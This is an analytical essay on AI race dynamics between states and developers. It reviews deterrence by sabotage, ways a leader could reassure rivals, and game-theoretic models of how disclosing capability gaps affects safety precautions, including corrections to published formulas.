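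For AI, proving that a data centre is not training a forbidden model might mean showing inspectors its layout, network and power supply, all of which would be useful to a saboteur. The leader could reveal less, for example by reporting only the total computing power in use. That would reduce the exposure, but for limits on AI to work, a rival would also need to know that inspectors had accounted for any other data centres.

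### Sabotage as a deterrent

One proposal for AI relies on the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying.

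This is close to Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, and like that case it requires rivals to see the project in time. They need transparency about its pace, which a single score does not give them.

It is doubtful that states could reliably detect a rival's bid for AI dominance. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. A state might overlook a project until it was too late to stop. It might also mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance and attack it. Companies' announcements could add to the confusion. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked the company's capabilities to American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*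 (Patell and Guest, 2026).

One reply is that a project of this size is hard to hide. It needs very large data centres, which satellites can photograph, and employees whom foreign governments can recruit or hack. Rivals would therefore probably know where the project was, but they would still have to work out what it was doing. An advance that came from a better algorithm might not change how the building looks.

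A second reply is that deterrence does not require certainty. In the worked example, B attacks when it is only 31 per cent sure, so A cannot count on getting away with a project because the evidence is ambiguous. This is a fair answer to the worry that a hidden bid would go unpunished, but it makes the other worry worse, because a state willing to act at 31 per cent will often sabotage projects that posed no threat.

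States could reduce both errors by letting each other inspect their data centres, but they would then face a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The scheme works only if the data centres remain vulnerable to attack, and inspections would make them more vulnerable. A leader might accept that in exchange for fewer false alarms, or it might move its computers underground and refuse inspections, which would weaken the deterrent and raise suspicion.

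Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack over AI is. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the range. Much of the disagreement concerns whether AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, which would let that state get its way on everything that matters indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. They add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to act in a crisis.

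### Showing that a lead is safe to live with

A leader could try to convince rivals that it would not abuse its lead, instead of hiding the lead or giving it up. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this if it were about to gain a decisive advantage. They use "trampling" for the outcome rivals fear most, in which the leader uses its AI to threaten another country's survival.

States usually make a promise believable by accepting a cost that an insincere state would not accept. Patell and Guest find that this often fails here. Suppose that peace is worth 50 to any leader, that a preventive attack would leave the leader with nothing, and that an aggressive leader would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. If reassuring rivals requires spending 40 at the outset, both restrained and aggressive leaders will do it. If it requires 60, only an aggressive leader will.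 The leader willing to bear a sunk cost like this can therefore be the one that rivals should fear. Costs that fall due later whatever the leader does, such as the upkeep of a military base, have the same defect.

The penalty has to depend on what the leader does with its advantage. A public promise meets this condition because breaking it damages the leader's reputation, but the damage would have to exceed 100 to stop the aggressive leader in the example. Patell and Guest doubt it would be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a state that dominated the world would need other countries' goodwill less.

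Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that the leader recovers by behaving well. Suppose the leader places assets worth 120 in escrow and forfeits them if it dominates other states. A restrained leader gets everything back. An aggressive leader would end up with 50 by keeping its word and 150 − 120 = 30 by breaking it, so it keeps its word too. This stops working if AI raises the gains from domination to 1,000, which they call the power shift problem. Whoever held the assets would also need to be able to keep them from a state that had just become far stronger than everyone else.

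Even a signal that accurately reveals the leader's intentions may not reassure rivals for long. Governments change, and people who want little from their rivals today may want more once they could easily take it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They think regular diplomacy could help by giving rivals fresh evidence of what the leader wants, although talk alone isn't convincing because a hostile leader could easily say the same things.

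The most complete reassurance would be to make the leader unable to trample its rivals. It could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for this, such as designing decisive weapons, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that refused to design a weapon might still contribute to research that led to one, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Rivals would also need to verify how the systems they knew about behaved and confirm that there were no others. As a more modest step, American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest expect that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be.

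A leader can reassure its rivals more easily when they are uncertain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. If a rival puts each of these at 50 per cent and treats them as independent, it sees a 12.5 per cent chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. If the leader then publishes results that raise the second probability to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to 22.5 per cent. To bring it back down, the leader has to persuade its rival that the probability of abuse is about 28 per cent instead of 50. A leader that plans to reveal a large lead would do well to put its guarantees in place first.

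## Why teams that know the gap may cut safety

A developer that never considers attacking its rivals can still cause a shared disaster by skipping precautions to finish first. How many it skips depends partly on what it knows about the others. Researchers who study this still build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong and colleagues published as a report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. According to its abstract, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. But the paper's formulas imply only that knowing the gap makes teams less careful when it is small and more careful when it is large.

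### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability, x, which is how fast it could build advanced AI if it took no precautions. The model draws each team's capability at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. As before, the winner's s is the chance of avoiding a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

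The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that goes from full safety to none adds 1 to its score. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions, provided the strongest takes full precautions. If μ is 10, two teams will be more than 1 apart about four times in five, and the weaker team then can't catch up by cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, describes μ as the average difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

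### How careful each team is

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. They have no reason to behave differently, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing gains it es, and the cut gains it 0.01 × es/μ on average. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its average payoff by 0.01/2. The gain and the reduction are equal when s = μ/(2e), which is the equilibrium. With n teams, the equilibrium is s = μ/(en), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

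With private information, a strong team knows it will probably win anyway, so it has less reason to take risks. Suppose both teams set their safety at the same fraction, k, of their capability. A team with capability x then beats every weaker rival, so its chance of winning is x/μ. Each unit of capability adds only 1 − k to a rival's score, so by cutting its safety by 0.01 the team can beat rivals that are up to 0.01/(1 − k) more capable. The gain from the cut is 0.01 × ekx/((1 − k)μ) and the loss is 0.01 × x/μ. These are equal when k = 1/(1 + e), so each team chooses s = x/(1 + e). With n teams the formula is s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

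With public information, both teams know the gap, so the leader can work out when the laggard would undercut its safety. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by setting its own safety just below s − gap. Winning that way is worth about s − gap to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = gap/e. At any higher s, the laggard does better by undercutting the leader, so the leader chooses gap/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e.

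For example, suppose the gap is 0.3 and e is 0.6. The leader chooses safety of 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to drop to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing (0.4 × 0.5). Emery-Xu and colleagues give the laggard's safety as (1 − e) × gap/e, which is also 0.2 here. This puts it right behind the leader, so the leader would lose if it added any precautions. The laggard never wins in this equilibrium, but its presence halves the leader's safety.

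### How much danger information adds

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk of disaster by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capabilities (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
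| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

When e is 1 and μ is 2, the exact risk is 0 with no information, 1/3 with private information and 5/12 with public information, so risk rises as teams know more, as the abstract suggests. But when e and μ are 0.5, public information is safer than private.

In the last case, the more capable of the two teams has an average capability of 2μ/3, or 0.33. With private information, its average safety is this capability divided by 1.5, or 0.22. With public information, its average safety is the average capability gap (μ/3, or 0.17) divided by 0.5, or 0.33.

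Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private when μ and e are both low. Their formulas imply more broadly that public information is safer for any number of teams whenever μ is less than e, unless e is exactly 1, in which case the two are equally dangerous. With two teams and e = 0.5, public information stays safer until μ reaches about 1.67, where both risks are 27 per cent. The abstract's claim that more knowledge adds danger is therefore stronger than the paper's results support. The abstract of the 2016 article is slightly more cautious, since it ends with the caveat that the results would have to persist in more realistic models.

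When μ is high, however, secrecy is much safer. With private information, a winner takes risks only if its capability is low, which rarely happens because a team with low capability wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which is much more common. If e is 1 and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public information.

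The no-information case is always the safest of the three, because a weak team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. But this case hardly applies to a developer that evaluates its own models' capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what states know and consider private information closer to real races. The useful comparison for developers today is therefore between private and public information.

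### Which gaps are safer to reveal

Two actual rivals care about the effect of revealing the particular gap between them. The next table shows the winner's safety for two pairs of teams when e is 0.9.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Winner's safety, private information | Winner's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

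When teams know only their own capability, a team at 1.0 takes moderate care because its rival is probably weaker. If it learns that its rival is at 0.9, it drops most of its precautions. A team at 0.7 is more worried about losing to begin with, and it can take more care once it learns that its rival is at 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply a threshold for when disclosure makes the winner safer, though their paper does not state it. Let x be the leader's capability, y the laggard's, and e how much each team minds losing to the other. Disclosure makes the winner safer if (x − y)/e is greater than x/(1 + e), which simplifies to y < x/(1 + e). The less the teams mind losing, the smaller the gap at which disclosure helps. The laggard must be below 53 per cent of the leader's capability if e is 0.9, below 67 per cent if e is 0.5, and below 91 per cent if e is 0.1.

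This rule assumes that the leader would take less than full precautions without disclosure, which is true if its capability is below 1 + e. A leader above that level already takes full precautions, so disclosure can't improve safety, and disclosing a small gap will reduce it. Many leaders are above that level when μ is high, which also explains why secrecy does better there.

In this model, unlike the bargaining model, the two teams have no conflict of interest over disclosure. The same team wins whether information is private or public, and the laggard gets 1 − e times whatever the leader gets. If disclosure makes the winner safer, both teams gain, except that the laggard is unaffected if e is 1. But neither team can tell beforehand whether the gap is large enough for that, because each knows only its own capability.

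Test scores can't go straight into the formula either, because capability there means how fast a team could finish. A laboratory whose AI completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks could be weeks or years behind one whose AI completes 70.

### Secrecy in practice

The comparison so far favours secrecy by assuming that teams kept in the dark form accurate beliefs about their rivals. If capabilities run from 0 to 1.2, a team of capability 1.0 with private information puts the chance that it is ahead at 83 per cent. A government that knows little about a foreign project may not reason like this. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects that a team without effective spies could not know it was leading. On this view, a cautious team would assume its rival was at least as far along, which would justify spending as little as possible on safety and considering drastic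 action outside the race.

In the model, teams that wrongly believe they are close choose much less safety. If both believe they are exactly level, they choose zero safety. For example, suppose e is 0.9 and the leader, at 0.7, thinks its rival is at 0.65 and believes the rival knows this too. The leader then chooses safety of about 0.06, whereas it would choose 0.67 if it knew the rival was at 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so take more risk than it would with complete information.

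Disclosure looks much better when it replaces a worst-case guess. If a team already assumes that its rival is close, confirming this does little further harm, while learning that the rival is far behind does a lot of good. This argument for disclosure is less persuasive when developers can keep their methods secret but not their results. AI companies that sell access to their models are partly in this position, because competitors can test what is on sale. Competitors know much less about unreleased models, which are the most likely to prompt a worst-case guess.

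Secrecy may also affect enmity, which is fixed in the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging, and that trust would also make it easier to agree to behave more safely than they would in equilibrium. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Even a modest increase in enmity could cancel the benefit of secrecy. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk is 19 per cent with private information and 23 per cent with public information. If secrecy raised e to 0.7, the risk with private information would be 24 per cent.

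### More competitors

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when information is public, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. With private information, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be weak, even though each team takes less care. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10 to 22 per cent with public information and lowers it from 3 to about 1 per cent with private information. At low values of μ, extra teams add danger in both cases. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, while splitting them up would help only in special circumstances and if the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

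In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how market structure affects the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

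They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so while others are racing, it may as well try to win. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't show this because its teams have no option to stay out.

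The same cutoff in the number of firms determines whether extra resources make firms safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, and they also increase the danger when the number of firms is above the cutoff. With only a few firms, they can reduce the danger because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. Limiting computing power could therefore make a race between only a few firms more dangerous.

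These results do not depend on firms learning the gap between them. The UChicago Harris article also reports that if one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down as well. Competitors are unlikely to believe that commitment unless they can check it, so transparency about a firm's pace and safety spending might be useful even where revealing its capability would do harm.

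More competitors do not make the outcome worse in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the different conclusions reflect different assumptions about how the competition works.

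Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that more laboratories make each one race harder, but finds that they would slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. Either immediate publication or a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch it to 69 months.

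Gan's result seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams take no precautions when they know they are equally capable. The models differ in what a team can gain by hurrying. In Armstrong's model, a team that cuts safety gets ahead of an equal rival and keeps the whole benefit. In Gan's, the rival receives every advance at once, so nobody can get ahead, and each laboratory bears the full danger that its own research adds. Publishing research could therefore remove the advantage of being ahead, while publishing scores would only reveal who has it. But Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late and hold some findings back, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

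### Other assumptions

*Information in risky technology races*, which extends the 2013 model, cautions against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own. Several of the 2013 model's assumptions affect what disclosure does.

The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity and know what it is. In practice, a government may have a good idea of its rival's capability but not of how much the rival fears losing. This matters because, with public information, the leader's choice of safety depends on the laggard's enmity. If the capability gap is 0.4 and the laggard's enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.8 and still win. If the leader wrongly believes that enmity is 0.9, it chooses 0.44 and takes unnecessary risks. If it believes that enmity is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it chooses 0.8 and can lose the race. A laggard that expects this choice would rather cut its own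 safety to just under 0.4 and win, for a payoff of about 0.4, than lose, for a payoff of 0.08. Exchanging capability scores would not remove this uncertainty about enmity.

The model also counts only the winner's safety, though a losing team can cause an accident before the race ends. It therefore misses part of the danger of revealing a small gap. When the teams at 1.0 and 0.9 learn each other's capabilities, the laggard's safety falls from 0.47 to 0.01, but this drop adds nothing to the model's risk because the laggard loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions too, and find that teams then take less care because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. By their formula, if e is 1, μ is 2 and both teams' precautions count equally, the risk with no information rises from 0 to 50 per cent.

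In the paper's model, each team chooses its safety level once and keeps to it. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, points out that a laboratory may change its precautions a great deal during a race, and may increase them sharply if its leaders come to believe that their work threatens human survival. The commenter therefore doubts that knowing one's own progress adds danger, but does not extend this doubt to knowledge about rivals. The objection weakens the case for the no-information scenario more than the case against revealing a small gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a race that unfolds over time, in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

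Finally, the model leaves out luck, so the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. A team close behind can therefore be sure of overtaking the leader by cutting its safety a little more, and this certainty drives safety towards zero when the gap is small. If a slightly higher score made winning only slightly more likely, both teams would have less to gain from giving up precautions.

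## How luck and the size of the gap change the result

Emery-Xu and colleagues rebuilt the model of Armstrong and colleagues with luck in it, in an article that appeared online in 2023 and in print in 2024. A state's performance, now written k, is still its capability minus its safety, but the state with the higher performance no longer wins for certain. State A's chance of winning against state B is

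exp(mk<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(mk<sub>A</sub>) + exp(mk<sub>B</sub>)),

where m is decisiveness and exp() is the exponential function, whose base of about 2.718 has nothing to do with enmity, e. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the luck disappears and the model turns back into the earlier one.

For example, suppose A's capability is 1.0, B's is 0.8, and both choose a safety level of 0.6. A's performance is then 0.2 higher than B's. If B cuts its safety level to 0.3, B's performance is 0.1 higher than A's.

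| Decisiveness | B's chance of winning at safety 0.6 | B's chance of winning at safety 0.3 | B's payoff at safety 0.6 | B's payoff at safety 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 40% | 55% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| m = 20 | 2% | 88% | 0.07 | 0.27 |

When m is 2, the cut raises B's chance of winning by only 15 percentage points and halves the value of a win, so B keeps its precautions. When m is 20, B would almost certainly lose without the same cut and would probably win with it, so B makes the cut. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous for this reason, regardless of what the states know about each other.

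### How close rivals recover their caution

Without luck, two states that know they are exactly level take no precautions, but their safety rises quickly as luck matters more. Suppose both choose safety s and one of them cuts it by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 × m/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es, so it gains 0.01 × mes/4 on average. It also loses 0.01/2 on average, because it wins half the time and the cut lowers its payoff when it wins. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 2/(me), and both states choose full safety if this formula gives more than 1. If e is 0.9, level rivals choose safety of 0.11 when m is 20, 0.44 when m is 5, and full safety once m is below about 2.2.

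Rivals that are far apart in capability respond much less. The next table gives the winner's average safety when both states know the gap and e is 0.9.

| Gap | m = 5 | m = 20 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A small cut in safety changes the odds most when the two sides' performance is nearly equal, so close rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners in a decisive race and the most reason to stop when luck matters more. With a gap of 0.6, luck can even make the winner slightly less careful on average, because the laggard takes fewer precautions and sometimes wins.

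### Disclosure against secrecy

When the model includes luck, revealing capabilities still makes distant rivals more careful and close ones less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that having no information is never riskier than having private information. In their simulation with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6, and less risky when m is below that.

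They argue that openness becomes safer than secrecy as luck matters more because close rivals who know each other's capabilities quickly regain their caution. A state that knows only its own capability expects some gap between itself and its rival, so a little more luck barely changes its odds at first, and it adds precautions more slowly. They conclude that openness is better early on, when research is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages.

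The crossover is open to doubt because the paper's formula for private information seems to be wrong when luck matters. When μ is close to 0, all states have almost the same capability, so they have nothing to learn about each other and all three information cases should lead to the same safety. But if e is 1, states choose a safety level of 2/m with no information and with public information, while the formula for private information gives about 1.39/m. The formula therefore understates how safely states would act if they kept their capabilities secret.

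The error affects the main result. At m = 5, the paper's formula gives a risk of about 40 per cent with private information, just above the 39 per cent with public information. Solving the private case numerically from the model's payoffs gives about 30 per cent. At m = 3, the risks are roughly 12 per cent with private information and 18 per cent with public. In this example, secrecy is therefore safer below m = 6 as well. Other values of μ and e could give a different order, but the paper's general advice to be open when decisiveness is low needs a new calculation to support it.

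The effect of revealing a particular gap is more certain. At m = 5 and the same values of μ and e, telling two teams each other's capabilities lowers the winner's average safety from about 0.7 to 0.45 when those capabilities are 1.0 and 0.9, but raises it from about 0.55 to 0.65 when they are 0.7 and 0.1. Luck makes both the harm from revealing a narrow gap and the benefit from revealing a wide one smaller than in the model without luck.

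The paper also makes a smaller mistake in the threshold it gives for very high m, the value of μ above which public information is riskier. For two teams, if μ is at least 1 + e, the risk without luck is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) with private information and (3μe − e²)/(3μ²) with public information. Public information is therefore riskier when μ exceeds ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). The published inequality cubes 1 + e instead of squaring it, so when e is 0.5 it gives 2.42 instead of 1.67.

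The corrected formula works for enmity (e) up to about 0.62. Above that, the threshold falls below 1 + e and has to be calculated differently. At e = 0.9 the threshold is 1.44, the same value as in the simulation, so without luck the risk at that level of enmity is 49 per cent whether information is public or private.

### When the loser's tests can also cause a disaster

As in the race without luck, states take less care when the loser's precautions also count towards overall safety. At m = 5 and e = 0.9, two equally capable rivals choose a safety level of 0.44 if only the winner's precautions count, but 0.24 if both sides' precautions count equally.

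When the rivals are unequal, the loser is usually the less capable state, which also tends to be the less careful one, so counting its tests adds more reckless behaviour to the total. In simulations with public information, the risk rises steadily as the loser's tests matter more, at both m = 5 and m = 10. If the race is also highly decisive, the risk can come close to its maximum even when enmity is low.

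A single estimate of the gap may therefore give false reassurance. A leader who is far ahead may take great care, but this does little to protect anyone from an accident in the laggard's laboratory.

### A laggard with reason to gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, focuses more on what the laggard does. Two states race over many rounds and always know the gap between them. Each state's knowledge of the technology rises at random through three levels. In every round, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. Until a state reaches the third level, where deployment is safe, the most powerful version it can build is also the most dangerous. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e.

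A hypothetical example shows why a gap can be dangerous. The leader deploys a version less powerful than the best it can build, which gives it a 13 per cent chance of winning the race and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in each round. The laggard can build something equally powerful but understands it less well, so each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster. The example assumes that knowledge grows so slowly that both can ignore its growth.

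The laggard loses 0.01 + 0.13e on average from each attempt by the leader, and 0.11 from each attempt of its own. Attempts by either side are equally likely to end the race, so the laggard does better by joining in if e is above about 0.77. The race then ends in disaster 43 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent if the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy the version the leader was using, and the risk falls back to 7 per cent.

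The laggard waits until it has caught up if enmity is lower, or if its technology is too weak to give it a reasonable chance of winning. Closing the gap then adds a second state deploying a risky technology and leaves less time for either to reach the safe version. So a gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is moderate. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe prove this pattern only for certain ranges of risk and speeds of progress, though their numerical results suggest it holds more widely.

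This seems to contradict the finding that close races are the most dangerous, because the models make different assumptions about catching up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up could win the race with a small cut in safety, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it can get the same chance of winning more safely. Which model suits AI better depends on whether a laggard is mainly slower than the leader or mainly understands its own systems less well. The *Safety Not Guaranteed* draft does not compare known gaps with secret ones, but it gives a reason to doubt that a wide gap is always safe to reveal to a hostile rival.

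It also shows how sharing safety findings could backfire. In one example, with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. A shared finding that cut the danger of an attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements would not do this, and at high enmity even modest ones are less likely to, because the states may already be deploying their riskiest systems.

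*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split between leader and laggard when states can only pause or race. It uses the same contest function as Emery-Xu and colleagues, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for the winner. If the two states are level, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, the paper's formulas imply that neither state wants to break a joint pause at m = 10 when it values a catastrophe at −1.6 or worse. At m = 5, where luck matters more, −0.76 is enough, so luck makes a pause easier to sustain.

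Suppose that m is 10 and one state has a lead of 0.2. The leader would keep to a joint pause no matter how little it minded a catastrophe, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard would keep to it only if it valued a catastrophe at about −3.6 or worse, since racing would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Disclosing the gap could therefore make the leader willing to pause while the laggard remains the obstacle.

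### Paying the laggard in discoveries

A leader in that position might offer the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a pact in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both do what they would have done without it, which is usually to race.

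The leader is then sure to be the first to reach "transformative AI", the breakthrough that ends the race. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only the leader tries out new systems and the laggard receives only those the leader has tested.

Whether both sides want the pact depends on the gap. In the draft's main worked case, the pact holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries and risk losing the race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

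It occurs when ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell. If they are worth less, any sufficiently wide gap prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts the pact or gives up without one. If they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race. Higher stakes can make a pact easier to reach. When the penalty for losing in the worked case falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a pact at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

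Paying a laggard to stop racing can work less well than sharing discoveries with it. Once the laggard stopped, the gap would widen until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse the money and race from the start. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Payments can still work, particularly when discoveries arrive slowly.

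Two states that exchanged capability scores could learn whether the gap between them allows such a pact. But the exchange could also prevent one, because a leader that might have offered to share when it overrated its rival would lose interest on learning that the rival was far behind. Nobody can use the draft's numbers to find the right gap for real AI developers, because there is no standard way to count discoveries.

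### How decisive the race is in 2026

Nobody has measured m for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. If one of two evenly matched rivals drops all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own, the odds go from even to about 400 to 1 at m = 6, but to less than 3 to 1 at m = 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must still search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the technology improves on an existing one. Stafford and Trager think the uncertain case fits AI better, at least in the near term, because nobody knows exactly which steps lead to transformative AI. They argue that information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the model assumes teams know exactly what it takes to win.

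Commercial competition also looks fairly indecisive. Customers can switch to a better model that arrives later, as Gan points out, and a company in second place can still make money. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of competition, with two firms that earn profits throughout and no finishing line. In one of the model's equilibria, a leader that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses until either the research or its rival catches up.

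In Gan's illustrative scenario, a laboratory with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with a third if all three are level. Each year of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. If dropping all precautions saved a laboratory a year, m would be about 0.9. For m to reach 6, precautions would have to delay it by 80 months. But Gan set the effect of a lead to make the model's laboratories spend half their computing power on research, so it is not evidence of how often real leaders are overtaken.

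The best argument for high decisiveness is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In Gan's scenario, half of the capability gain comes in the last three of the 18 months. Near the end, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in capability. If that lead also brought a lasting military advantage, a later and better model would be of little use to the losing state.

In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that media excitement about language models could make states race harder than the facts justified, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That estimate no longer holds up well. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow capability development so that safety work could catch up, and that the heads of other leading American AI companies supported the idea. But fast progress alone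 does not make a race decisive, because several developers can advance quickly and keep overtaking one another.

The race for customers in 2026 therefore looks less decisive than a race between states to automate AI research might be. Governments will act on how decisive they believe the race is. A government that thinks the final stretch has begun may cut its precautions over a narrow gap it would otherwise have tolerated. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state may cut precautions even if it considers the race wide open, because it thinks its rival believes otherwise.

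Low decisiveness would not make the race safe either. Halving it in Gan's scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling it raises the probability to 81 per cent. When decisiveness is low, each laboratory still considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates for everyone.

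## Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Most of the race models so far let each developer choose its precautions only once, so a developer cannot slow down on condition that a rival does the same. Stafford and Trager point out that such models cannot show whether the threat of a renewed race would keep developers to an agreement.

A government that will slow down only if its rival does needs to know how fast the rival is advancing, and exchanging capability scores does not provide that information. If each government could see whether the other had stopped, either could offer to pause for as long as its rival did.

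At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In September, Amodei called for pacing, a slowdown that would hold capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

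### How far two firms will go in full view

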